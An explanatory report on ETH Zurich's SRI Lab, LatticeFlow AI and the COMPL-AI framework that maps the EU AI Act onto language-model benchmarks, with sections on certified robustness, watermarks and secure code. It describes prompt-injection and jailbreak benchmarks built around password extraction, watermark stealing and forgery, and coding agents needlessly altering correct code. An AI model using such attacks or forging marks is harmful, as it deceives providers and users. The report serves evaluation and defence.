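# ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, LatticeFlow AI and the COMPL-AI framework for the EU AI Act

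## The lab, LatticeFlow AI and the EU AI Act

COMPL-AI is an open-source framework for testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, against the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Three organisations published it in October 2024: the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university; LatticeFlow AI, a Zurich company that grew out of the lab; and INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia. The framework interprets the Act's legal phrases as properties an engineer can measure and provides a suite of benchmarks for measuring them. Each benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers.

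Such a translation is useful because the Act leaves many details unspecified. Article 15, for instance, requires makers of certain sensitive AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and sets no figure for any of them. The EU intends official technical standards to fill that gap, but in October 2024 none existed, and COMPL-AI provided its own interpretation. Its senior researchers came from the field of proving that software behaves correctly, and some of them also run a business that tests AI systems.

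### Martin Vechev and his lab

Martin Vechev, who leads the SRI Lab, is a full professor of computer science at ETH Zurich. He grew up in Sofia, took his first degree at Simon Fraser University in Canada and his doctorate at Cambridge, and worked as a researcher at IBM in New York from 2007 to 2011, according to INSAIT's *Prof. Martin Vechev*. His background is in programming languages, where he won the Robin Milner Young Researcher Award, and specifically in program analysis. A program analyser examines another program to work out what it can do, such as crash or leak a password. Ordinary testing tries only some inputs, whereas a sound analysis covers all of them at once and so can rule an error out.

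The group began with that kind of work. In 2015 it was still called the Software Reliability Lab, according to *Martin Vechev*, a SPLASH conference biography from that year. The group first used machine learning to study code. In 2014 it released JSNice, which learns from existing JavaScript how programmers name things and uses this to make obscure code readable. In 2018 the researchers began applying program analysis to neural networks. The SRI Lab's news archive for that period lists a paper on certifying the safety and robustness of deep learning, and the release of ERAN, a tool for analysing networks. A neural network is also a program, made up of a long chain of arithmetic, so the same kind of reasoning can sometimes prove that no small change to an image will alter the label the network gives it.

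Vechev's two grants from the European Research Council reflect the same progression. The first, in 2015, funded work on AI for programming. The second, in 2022, funded work on making deep learning systems mathematically certifiable. The news site The Recursive put the second grant at €2 million.

By 2024 much of the lab's news was about language models. One project detected passages in which a model contradicts itself, and another showed how to steal watermarks, the hidden statistical patterns that identify text as machine-made. The SRI Lab now describes its research as reliable, secure and trustworthy machine learning "with emphasis on large language models". Its subjects include the evaluation of models, their use in mathematics and coding, privacy, watermarking and AI regulation. It still lists certification of robustness and fairness, as well as quantum computing, for which it created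 a programming language called Silq.

Six companies have come out of the lab: DeepCode (AI for finding faults in code), ChainSecurity (verification of blockchain programs), LatticeFlow AI, NetFabric (AI for computer systems), LogicStar (AI agents that work on code) and Invariant Labs (security for AI agents). In 2020, the cybersecurity company Snyk bought DeepCode and the accounting firm PwC bought ChainSecurity. Invariant Labs has since been bought too. Vechev co-founded DeepCode, ChainSecurity and LatticeFlow AI.

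Vechev is also "Founder and Architect" of INSAIT, according to his biography on the SRI Lab's site. INSAIT is a computer science and artificial intelligence institute created in partnership with ETH Zurich and EPFL, the other Swiss federal university of technology. Vechev thus has a part in all three organisations behind COMPL-AI. Of the framework's twelve authors, Petar Tsankov and Pavol Bielik run LatticeFlow AI as chief executive and chief technology officer, and Nikola Konstantinov teaches at INSAIT. All three are former members of the Zurich group, according to the SRI Lab's list of alumni. Because the three organisations belong to one closely connected circle of researchers, their agreement with one another should not count as independent confirmation.

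### LatticeFlow AI

Vechev, Tsankov and Bielik started LatticeFlow AI in 2020. Tsankov had finished his doctorate at ETH in 2016 and had already co-founded ChainSecurity. According to his SRI Lab page, he also co-authored AI2, the lab's 2018 system for certifying neural networks. The company's first publicised funding was $2.8 million. In October 2024, SiliconANGLE's *LatticeFlow releases framework for checking LLMs’ compliance with the EU AI Act* (2024) put its venture funding at more than $14 million. Simplify's *LatticeFlow AI*, an entry on a jobs site, lists total funding of $14.8 million and 11 to 50 employees. The Swiss Innovation Agency has also given the company public money for a platform to link AI governance with technical tests.

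In its first years, LatticeFlow AI mostly checked image models and the data used to train them. A model that recognises objects in photographs may do well on average but still fail on a particular kind of picture, such as those taken at night or in fog. These "blind spots" often result from faulty or missing training data. Headlines in the company's newsroom from 2023 and 2024 concern tools for repairing blind spots, a collaboration with the US Army, errors in a dataset of railway scenes, and the detection of deepfakes. When COMPL-AI came out, SiliconANGLE still described the company's product mainly as a platform for finding technical faults in training data, and said it also helped organisations make their neural networks meet safety requirements.

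Generative AI then became the main business. In May 2025 the company announced a service that assesses the risks of language models for firms considering them. LatticeFlow AI's *LatticeFlow Launches AI Insights* billed it as the first independent service of its kind. The company later bought AI Sonar, whose software finds the AI systems already running inside an organisation. In March 2026 it put its platform on the online store of SAP, the German business software company, according to TechIntelPro's *LatticeFlow AI Partners with SAP to Enable Enterprise AI Risk Control* (2026).

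Since July 2026 the company has sold all this as a single platform, aimed especially at AI agents, which are systems that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. Customers can take an inventory of their AI systems, test them, run automated attacks on them to find security holes, and produce reports for their boards. The company names SAP, the Swiss energy group Axpo and the financial-technology firm Unique AI among its users (LatticeFlow AI (2026) also lists an unnamed industrial group and an unnamed healthcare company). A newer offer, the AI Risk Center, is a continuing service that combines the software with the company's own experts.

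AI Atlas, one part of the platform, is very similar to COMPL-AI. It is a public registry of more than 40 governance frameworks, including the EU AI Act, with technical controls and ready-made tests for each. Customers run the tests through the platform. On its home page, *Control AI Risk in the Agentic World*, LatticeFlow AI also advertises its work for a client, PastaHR, for which it produced measurable evidence on accuracy, robustness and security under the Act.

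LatticeFlow AI sells evaluations similar to those COMPL-AI provides for free. The free framework advertises the paid service, and the company gains when businesses come to believe that complying with the Act requires technical testing. Outsiders can rerun the open-source code, which limits how far this commercial interest could distort the scores. It could more easily affect the choice of what to test and how the company presents the results.

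On 16 September 2026 LatticeFlow AI announced a benchmark of political bias in AI models. In *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026), the company claimed that bias has intensified as Chinese models spread, and that its benchmark is the first independent framework for measuring the problem. The second claim is hard to accept because Lim and Röttger (2026) had published an academic test of political bias in American and Chinese models six months earlier. They wrote 36,000 realistic prompts asking models for texts on 60 political issues drawn from national news outlets in both countries, and varied both the language of the prompt and the origin of the model. Language mattered more than origin on issues concerning China, particularly sovereignty and human rights. Origin better predicted differences on American governance and foreign policy, so a single bias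 score for each model would not show which factor mattered more on which issues.

The first claim also needs qualifying. In October 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reported tests by Vals AI, another company that evaluates models. Vals AI put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models, in several languages and with varying information about who was asking. Ozerov counted an answer as leaning towards China if, for example, it agreed with official positions or took the side of government authority. Some Chinese models criticised China openly. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and listed the documented areas. LatticeFlow AI itself has since reported in a headline that another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, "Breaks the Chinese AI Bias Pattern", though with "a Catch", so even by the company's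 own account Chinese models do not all behave alike.

### What the Act regulates

The EU AI Act sorts AI mainly by what people use it for. It prohibits the practices in its top category regardless of any safeguards. These include scoring citizens on their social behaviour, manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm, and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet.

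The next category is high-risk systems, which are legal but carry strict duties. Some are stand-alone systems used in areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Others are part of products that already need safety approval under EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document it, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and meet the Article 15 requirement of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 50 sets lighter transparency duties for many other systems. Providers of chatbots must ensure that users know they are dealing with a machine, and under Article 50(2) providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must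 mark the output in a form that software can detect.

A separate set of rules covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models, which can serve many different tasks. Their providers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The Act classes the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, including by trying to provoke unwanted behaviour, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

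COMPL-AI tests language models, but the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply to systems with a particular purpose, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The language model is only one component of that program, and the same model may also be used in a recipe app. Testing the model alone can give the maker of the hiring program useful evidence, but it cannot establish whether the program complies.

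Only the Act's articles and annexes are legally binding. The 180 recitals before them are numbered paragraphs in which the legislators explain their aims. Courts use the recitals to interpret the articles but do not enforce them as duties. Recital 27, for instance, lists ethical principles such as transparency, fairness and technical robustness, and describes them as non-binding.

Harmonised standards and the Code of Practice add practical detail to the Act's articles. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published the reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted under the Commission's direction, covers GPAI models.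 Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all GPAI providers, and a longer one on safety and security is for those whose models pose systemic risk. Providers can choose to sign the Code and use it to demonstrate compliance. Those who don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties due to start in stages. Nearly all the remaining duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk rules. Many guides still give the old date. The delay is sixteen months for stand-alone systems, as the National Law Review notes, and a year for systems within regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay partly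 because the technical standards were late.

The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the one for older GPAI models, which comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply | Change under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions | None |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers | None |
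| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties (Article 50); enforcement against GPAI providers | Extra time for some older content generators |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; content marking by older generators | New bans; new deadline |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for GPAI models on the market before 2 August 2025 | None |
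| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the areas in Annex III | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I | Moved from 2 August 2027 |

The content-marking rules changed much less than those for high-risk systems. Only generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 received extra time, until 2 December; newer ones had to comply from the start. The other transparency duties, such as those for chatbots and deepfakes, kept their August date, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also widened the legal basis for companies to process personal data to detect bias. This could make some fairness tests easier to carry out.

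The GPAI duties therefore already apply to providers of new language models, and the authorities can enforce them. The models that COMPL-AI scored in October 2024 are older, and their providers have until August 2027 to comply. Article 15 will not bind a company that builds a hiring tool on any of these models until December 2027. Until then, a benchmark result on accuracy or robustness can help the company prepare, but it cannot show a breach of a high-risk duty.

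## How the lab proves robustness and tests language models

An image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Developers can search for these with attack programs, but even if a search finds none, a better attack might succeed. In its work on certified robustness, the SRI Lab aims to prove that no adversarial example exists within a stated range of changes.

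### What a certificate covers

A classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Take an image x that belongs to class c, and let ε be the most that any single pixel may change. The network is robust at x if class c keeps the highest score for every permitted image x′:

f<sub>c</sub>(x′) > f<sub>i</sub>(x′) for every other class i, and for every x′ whose pixels all lie within ε of those of x.

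A certificate is a proof of this statement for one image and one value of ε. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and a verifier certifies.

There are too many permitted images to test one by one. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) describe a handwritten 8 in which an attacker may brighten 84 of the pixels, which allows more than 10<sup>1154</sup> different images. They instead used abstract interpretation, an established technique for analysing ordinary programs. The analyser starts with a geometric shape that contains all the permitted images and works out what each layer of the network does to the whole shape. Where the exact result would be too complicated, it uses a simpler shape that encloses it. If the correct class has the highest score at every point of the final shape, the network is proven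 to classify every permitted image correctly, because the shape contains every output those images can produce. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the points where the correct class doesn't score highest may be ones that the network never produces.

The choice of shape is a trade-off between precision and speed. A box, which is one interval for each number, is the fastest to compute. Zonotopes (symmetrical shapes with slanted sides) and general polyhedra fit more tightly but take longer to compute. One of Gehr and colleagues' illustrations encloses four points with whole-number coordinates in each shape. The box contains nine such points in total, the zonotope seven and the polyhedron five.

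AI2 could prove useful properties of image networks with 53,000 neurons. It took a few minutes on networks of 1,200 neurons or more, while Reluplex, an earlier exact tool, took hours. The experiments used only ten images from each of two standard datasets.

### Why the link between values matters

A network with a single input shows where boxes go wrong. Its building block is the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let

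h<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(x + 1), h<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(x), y = h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>.

The task is to prove that y is always greater than 0.5. With intervals, h<sub>1</sub> lies in [1, 2] and h<sub>2</sub> in [0, 1]. The smallest possible difference is 1 − 1 = 0 and the largest is 2 − 0 = 2, so y lies in [0, 2] and the proof fails. But y can equal 0 only if h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> are both 1, and the first requires x = 0 while the second requires x = 1. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible combination because it treats the two values as independent.

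An analysis that records how each value depends on x avoids the problem. Neither x + 1 nor x is ever negative here, so h<sub>1</sub> = x + 1 and h<sub>2</sub> = x. Subtracting gives y = 1 for every x, which proves the property.

This case is easy because neither ReLU receives an input that changes sign. When the input ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the graph of the ReLU bends at zero and no single straight line matches it. DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) presented in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, encloses the graph between two lines:

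- above: ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)
- below: either ReLU(x) ≥ 0 or ReLU(x) ≥ x

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. If l = −1 and u = 1, it is (x + 1)/2, which allows a value of 0.5 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. The lower bounds 0 and x are both valid, and using both would be tighter, but the number of constraints could then grow rapidly as the analysis moves through the layers. DeepPoly keeps the one that gives the smaller area, which is 0 if u ≤ −l and x otherwise.

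Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with DeepZ, an earlier zonotope-based tool, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, DeepPoly certified 69% of the images tested on a network of 1,810 hidden units, against 46% for DeepZ. On the largest network, with 88,500 hidden units, DeepPoly certified 97% at ε = 0.1, but DeepZ did equally well in a third of the time. DeepPoly also proved that a small network would recognise one image of a 3 rotated to any angle from −45 to 65 degrees, even after tiny changes to each pixel. The researchers had to divide the range of angles into 220 parts, and the proof took about eight minutes.

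### Training networks that are easier to certify

Better analysis helps only so much when a network is hard to analyse, so certified training changes the network itself. DiffAI, a method the lab published in 2018, puts a box around each training image, passes the box through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce the worst error that the final box allows. Because the final box also contains outputs that can't occur, training penalises errors the network can't make, and the network becomes less accurate on ordinary images.

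SABR, a later method from the lab, reduces that penalty. It first runs an attack to find a permitted image that the network handles badly, then draws a much smaller box around that image. The smaller box leaves out many of the permitted changes, so training doesn't prove that the network is robust, and a separate verifier has to check the finished network.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) reran the main methods on one network design with carefully tuned settings. Their paper, *CTBENCH*, appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025. The table gives the method with the highest certified accuracy for each task. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs.

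| Images and largest change per pixel | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, certified training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5% | 98.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 78.8% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | 36.0% | 27.7% |

Training networks to be certifiably robust lowers their accuracy slightly on handwritten digits and greatly on photographs. Progress has also been slower than individual papers suggested, because much of the newer methods' claimed advantage disappeared once the older methods had the same tuning. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, plain interval training reached a certified accuracy of 35.3%, almost the same as the best newer method. The newer method's main gain was in accuracy on unaltered images, which rose from 48.5% to 54.3%.

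A network without certificates may still be robust. For the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the verifier certified 64.4% of images and the attacks failed on 67.7%, so the true share of robustly classified images lies between the two. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, produced a second network that withstood attack on 72.4% of images and had 88.7% accuracy on unaltered ones. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images it tried on this network, even with 1,000 seconds for each. The second network may well be more robust than the first, but the evidence for this is only that known attacks failed.

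### The limits of the bounds

The lab has also studied whether better training could ever close this gap. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired and has almost exact interval bounds. This is encouraging, but it does not make such a network easy to find. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020), from outside the lab, extended the result to other kinds of network and showed that no efficient general construction exists.

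Two years later, *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proved that there is a dataset of three points on a line for which intervals fail to prove some valid robustness requirement, whichever ReLU network classifies the points. This is compatible with the 2019 theorem, which tolerates a small error, because the 2021 theorem requires proofs for regions that come arbitrarily close to points with the other label. For networks with a single hidden layer, intervals can fail even when there are clear gaps between the regions. If points with alternating labels are 2 apart and each needs a safe radius of 0.5, intervals cannot certify any such network once there are nine points, although a network that is robust on them exists.

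Tighter bounds have limits too. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), also from the lab, showed that DeepPoly's bounds can be exact for convex functions of one variable made up of straight pieces. But no ReLU network that computes the maximum of two variables has exact bounds if each ReLU is treated separately. For example, a network can compute the maximum as max(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) = x<sub>2</sub> + ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so does the maximum, but even the tightest bounds of this kind allow values up to 1.5.

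Methods that consider several neurons together handle the maximum correctly. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that these methods still have a limit, a "universal convex barrier". For any fixed method of this type and any size of error, there is a network on which the method's error is larger. Mao, Zhang and Vechev have also formalised their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

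The imprecision comes from the convex shape itself, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If a layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never their midpoint, (1, 1), any convex shape that encloses the outputs must still include (1, 1). In Mao, Zhang and Vechev's example, the next layers add up each coordinate's distance from 1. The true minimum of this sum is 1, but the analysis cannot rule out 0.

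A verifier can get around the barrier by splitting the problem into cases, treating separately the network inputs that make a given ReLU's input positive and those that make it negative. Within each case that ReLU is a straight line, which is enough to give the exact bound of 1 in the example of the maximum. But each split can double the number of cases, so n undecided neurons can lead to 2<sup>n</sup> cases. The best current verifiers combine such splitting with convex bounds, and the computation they need grows exponentially with the size of the network.

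### Why language models need a different approach

Large language models have billions of weights. They are far larger than DeepPoly's largest test network, which had 88,500 hidden units, even though units and weights are different quantities. Language models also multiply computed values by one another when they relate the words of a text, which is harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. Certification also requires the weights, which many companies keep secret.

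Even with a much faster verifier, researchers would still have to decide what to prove about a language model. Robustness for images relies on a measure of small change and a single correct label, and text often has neither. Changing "now" to "not" alters one letter but can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while two sentences with the same meaning may share no words. A request for a program or advice has many acceptable answers.

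The lab mostly runs tests on language models. Its recent subjects include sycophancy in mathematical proofs and the judgement of coding agents. In March 2026, the SRI Lab reported that when code was already correct, agents still tried to "fix" it more than half the time. These tests can show that a weakness exists. When they find none, they give only an upper bound on robustness, without the proven minimum that certification also provides for image networks.

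### Inferring personal details from text

Most research on privacy in language models used to concern memorisation, where a model repeats personal data from its training text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) studied a different danger, which is that a model can work out facts about the writer of a text it has never seen before. Someone who never states their home town or age may still reveal them by mentioning a local festival, a type of tram or the year they left school. A person could also piece these clues together, but a model can do it cheaply for a very large number of people.

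Staab and colleagues tested how well existing models inferred personal attributes in this way and concluded that they could do so at a previously unattainable scale. They also studied chatbots that ask harmless-looking questions to draw out revealing answers. Neither of the usual defences worked well. Anonymisation software left enough clues in the text for the models to use, and safety training did not reliably stop them from making the inferences.

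The models in that study are now several generations old, so its results don't show how accurate current models are or how often they refuse. Its distinction still matters for testing, because a model could pass every check for memorised personal data and still be very good at profiling strangers.

### Forging and removing watermarks

A provider adds a text watermark while the model is generating text. In a common design, a secret rule slightly favours some words over others at each step. Readers don't notice, but a detector that knows the rule can check whether the favoured words appear more often than they would by chance. The evidence is weaker in short texts because they contain fewer word choices.

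The SRI Lab has studied "watermark stealing", in which an outsider learns enough about a watermark's hidden pattern from the model's output that they could remove the mark from machine-written text or add it to text the model never produced. Forgery is in some ways the more awkward problem, since it could make a provider appear responsible for somebody else's words. Tests of a watermark therefore have to cover deliberate attacks as well as ordinary detection. This matters for the EU AI Act because Article 50(2) requires marking to be robust as far as technically feasible.

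### Security of AI-written code

Code is easier to test than most text, because a tester can check whether a program works and try to break into it. Vero and colleagues (2025) did both in *BaxBench*, a collaboration between the lab and researchers at LogicStar, UC Berkeley and INSAIT. In each task, a model writes the backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server and handles users' data. There are 392 tasks, made up of 28 assignments in each of 14 programming frameworks. The testers run each program in isolation, check that it does its job, and then attack it with exploits that security experts wrote for that assignment.

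A successful exploit shows a real security hole, so false alarms should be rare. A program that withstands the tested exploits may still have holes that nobody tested for, so the security score is an upper limit. In the published version of *BaxBench*, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct programs in 62% of cases, and the testers could break into around half of each model's correct programs.

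Fixed benchmarks go out of date as their tasks end up in training data and models improve, and experts have to write new exploits by hand. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) automates this work with language models. All five authors are at ETH, and one is also at Snyk, which bought DeepCode. GPT-5 invents an assignment, writes tests for it and looks for likely weaknesses, while several models supply sample programs. To check an exploit, GPT-5 makes a second version of a sample program, either repairing the weakness or introducing it, without seeing the exploit's code. The system accepts the exploit only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the safe one.

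Generating a new assignment takes about two hours and costs less than $4. A person then spends 15 minutes checking it, whereas writing one by hand takes three hours.

Von Arx and colleagues first tried the system on the original BaxBench assignments. Its functional tests agreed with the experts' tests on 80.9% of programs, and some of the disagreements exposed mistakes in BaxBench itself. Its exploits found security holes in more than twice as many programs as the experts' exploits did. The researchers inspected all 71 exploits by hand and found only one that was unsound, which suggests that most of the additional holes are real. Among 2,227 working programs, the system passed 164 that the experts' exploits had caught, mostly because it didn't check for passwords stored as plain text. The main results exclude attacks that exhaust a server's resources, because both the human and the automated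 versions often raised false alarms.

The team then generated 40 new assignments. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, wrote working programs 83% of the time, but only 36% of its programs were both working and secure. More than half of its working programs had a security flaw that the tests could exploit. On the assignments with the most functions, 83% of its programs still worked, but the share that were both working and secure fell to 25%. Because GPT-5 helped build the benchmark, the team also generated 40 assignments with a separate set of models. The rankings were nearly the same, and the team found no sign that models did systematically better on tasks they had helped create.

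These models date from 2025, and newer ones are much better at programming. On the original BaxBench assignments, 60% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's solutions already worked and were secure, although that figure leaves out resource exhaustion and so is not directly comparable with the 2025 results. The *Agent Security League*, a separate benchmark from the security company Endor Labs that tests coding agents on real-world tasks, suggests that the gap between working and secure code lasted at least into spring 2026. The best functional score was 84.9% and the best security score 24%, with GPT-5.5 running in the coding tool Cursor.

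## How COMPL-AI turns the EU AI Act into test scores

COMPL-AI is based on six ethical principles from a recital of the EU AI Act. The researchers sorted technical requirements under these principles and attached benchmarks to most of the requirements. Every benchmark gives a number from 0 to 1, where higher is better. A requirement's score is the average of its benchmarks, a principle's score is the average of its requirements, and the overall score is the average of the principles.

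The team went through the whole Act, picked out the duties relevant to language models, and restated each as a property that AI researchers already study. It had no access to the products built on the models, so where the Act places a duty on a whole system, the team tested the underlying model as far as it could.

This produced eighteen requirements, twelve of which have benchmarks. There are 27 benchmarks in total, according to *How law-abiding is AI?*, Sciena's article about the project. Corrigibility and explainability have no test. The general description and environmental impact rely on forms that the provider fills in, and the summaries of risks and evaluations reuse other results.

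### From Articles 15 and 55 to cyberattack resilience

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit their vulnerabilities. It lists the threats that defences should address where appropriate: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For GPAI models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure".

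Someone who can only send prompts to a model cannot check much of this, such as the data centre's security or who had access to the training data. The team therefore narrowed the requirement to prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules.

One of the two benchmarks, TensorTrust, comes from a game about a password. The model's instructions are to reply "access granted" only to a user who enters the right password, and never to reveal it. Players wrote 126,000 attacks and 46,000 defences. The score is the share of attacks that fail to make the model either grant access or reveal the password. The other benchmark, LLM RuLES, has 14 scenarios with fixed rules, such as keeping a secret or refereeing a game of rock-paper-scissors. Its score is the share of test cases in which the model breaks no rule.

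GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.66 on TensorTrust and 0.88 on LLM RuLES, an average of 0.77. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.84 and 0.76, an average of 0.80. The two benchmarks rank the models in opposite orders, but this isn't visible in the averages. Both benchmarks use prompts that people wrote in advance, whereas a real attacker can change tactics after each refusal.

Article 15 gives this kind of testing some legal basis by requiring the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. But it sets no pass mark, so nobody can say whether a score of 0.77 is "appropriate".

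### From Articles 13 and 14 to interpretability

Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 adds that the people overseeing such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available.

Researchers can interpret a very simple model by reading its rules, but the COMPL-AI team judged that most methods of studying the internal workings of large language models did not yet scale to realistic uses. The team instead measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence in each, about 80 should be correct.

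The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts N answers into groups by confidence, then compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct:

ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/N) × |acc<sub>b</sub> − conf<sub>b</sub>|

Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in group b, acc<sub>b</sub> the share that are correct and conf<sub>b</sub> the average confidence. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is 90% confident in five answers, of which four are right, and 60% confident in the other five, of which two are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Subtracting this from 1 gives a score of 0.85, where higher is better.

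COMPL-AI measures calibration in two ways. In the first, the model answers trivia questions from TriviaQA and then assesses whether each answer was correct. In the second, the model solves puzzles from the BIG-Bench collection by picking the film that a row of emoji describes, and the tester records the probability the model gave to each option. GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.0 on the first and 0.95 on the second, for an average of 0.98.

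Calibration helps a deployer decide how far to trust an answer, but it doesn't explain the answer. A model that is 50% sure of everything and right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but a recruiter could not learn from its calibration why it ranked one applicant above another. The team acknowledged that its metrics miss parts of interpretability.

### The other requirements

The table gives the remaining sixteen requirements, the main provisions the team cited for each, and what they apply to.

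| Requirement | Main basis | Applies to | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and predictability | Articles 15, 55 | High-risk systems; GPAI models with systemic risk | Altered questions; consistency of forecasts and descriptions |
| Corrigibility | Article 7 | High-risk systems | None |
| Training data suitability | Article 10, Annex XI | High-risk systems; GPAI models | Toxic language and bias in the training data |
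| No copyright infringement | Article 53 | GPAI models | Reciting passages from copyrighted books |
| User privacy protection | Article 2 | High-risk systems; GPAI models | Supplying a named person's email address |
| Capabilities, performance and limitations | Articles 13, 51, 53 | High-risk systems; all GPAI models | Knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and coding |
| Disclosure of AI presence | Article 50(1) | Any system that interacts directly with people | 74 questions on whether the model is human |
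| Traceability | Article 50(2) | Any system that generates content | Detecting a watermark, before and after paraphrasing |
| Explainability | Article 13 | High-risk systems | None |
| Summary of risks | Articles 9, 27 | High-risk systems | Reuses other results |
| Summary of evaluations | Articles 53, 55 | GPAI models | Reuses other results |
| General description | Articles 11, 53 | High-risk systems; GPAI models | Form |
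| Absence of bias | Articles 10, 15, Annex XI | High-risk systems; GPAI models | Stereotypes in answers, completions and word probabilities |
| Absence of discrimination | Article 10, Annex IV | High-risk systems; GPAI models | Income predictions; film recommendations |
| Environmental impact | Articles 40, 95, Annex XI | High-risk systems; GPAI models | Form for estimating energy use and carbon emissions |
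| Harmful content and toxicity | Recitals 75, 110 | High-risk systems; GPAI models | Toxic language in responses to suggestive or harmful prompts |

### Weak links between the law and the tests

Recital 27 of the EU AI Act lists seven non-binding principles from 2019 guidelines by an expert group that the European Commission appointed. COMPL-AI uses the six that the recital defines and omits accountability, which the recital only names. The principles' non-binding status matters little where they serve as headings for duties found elsewhere in the Act, but the team cited no binding article for harmful content.

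COMPL-AI derives no technical requirement from human agency and oversight, one of the six principles. The team reasoned that this principle concerns society and whole systems, and so demands nothing specific of the underlying model. That is reasonable for a test of models, although Article 14 does set concrete duties for high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. COMPL-AI's overall score covers the other five principles and doesn't measure these abilities.

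Corrigibility has a weaker basis in the EU AI Act. In AI safety, the word usually describes an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. *Article 7* of the Act applies the phrase "easily corrigible or reversible" to outcomes, such as a wrongly refused loan. The article places no duty on providers, but lists whether an outcome can be corrected among several criteria for the Commission to consider when it adds or changes uses on the high-risk list.

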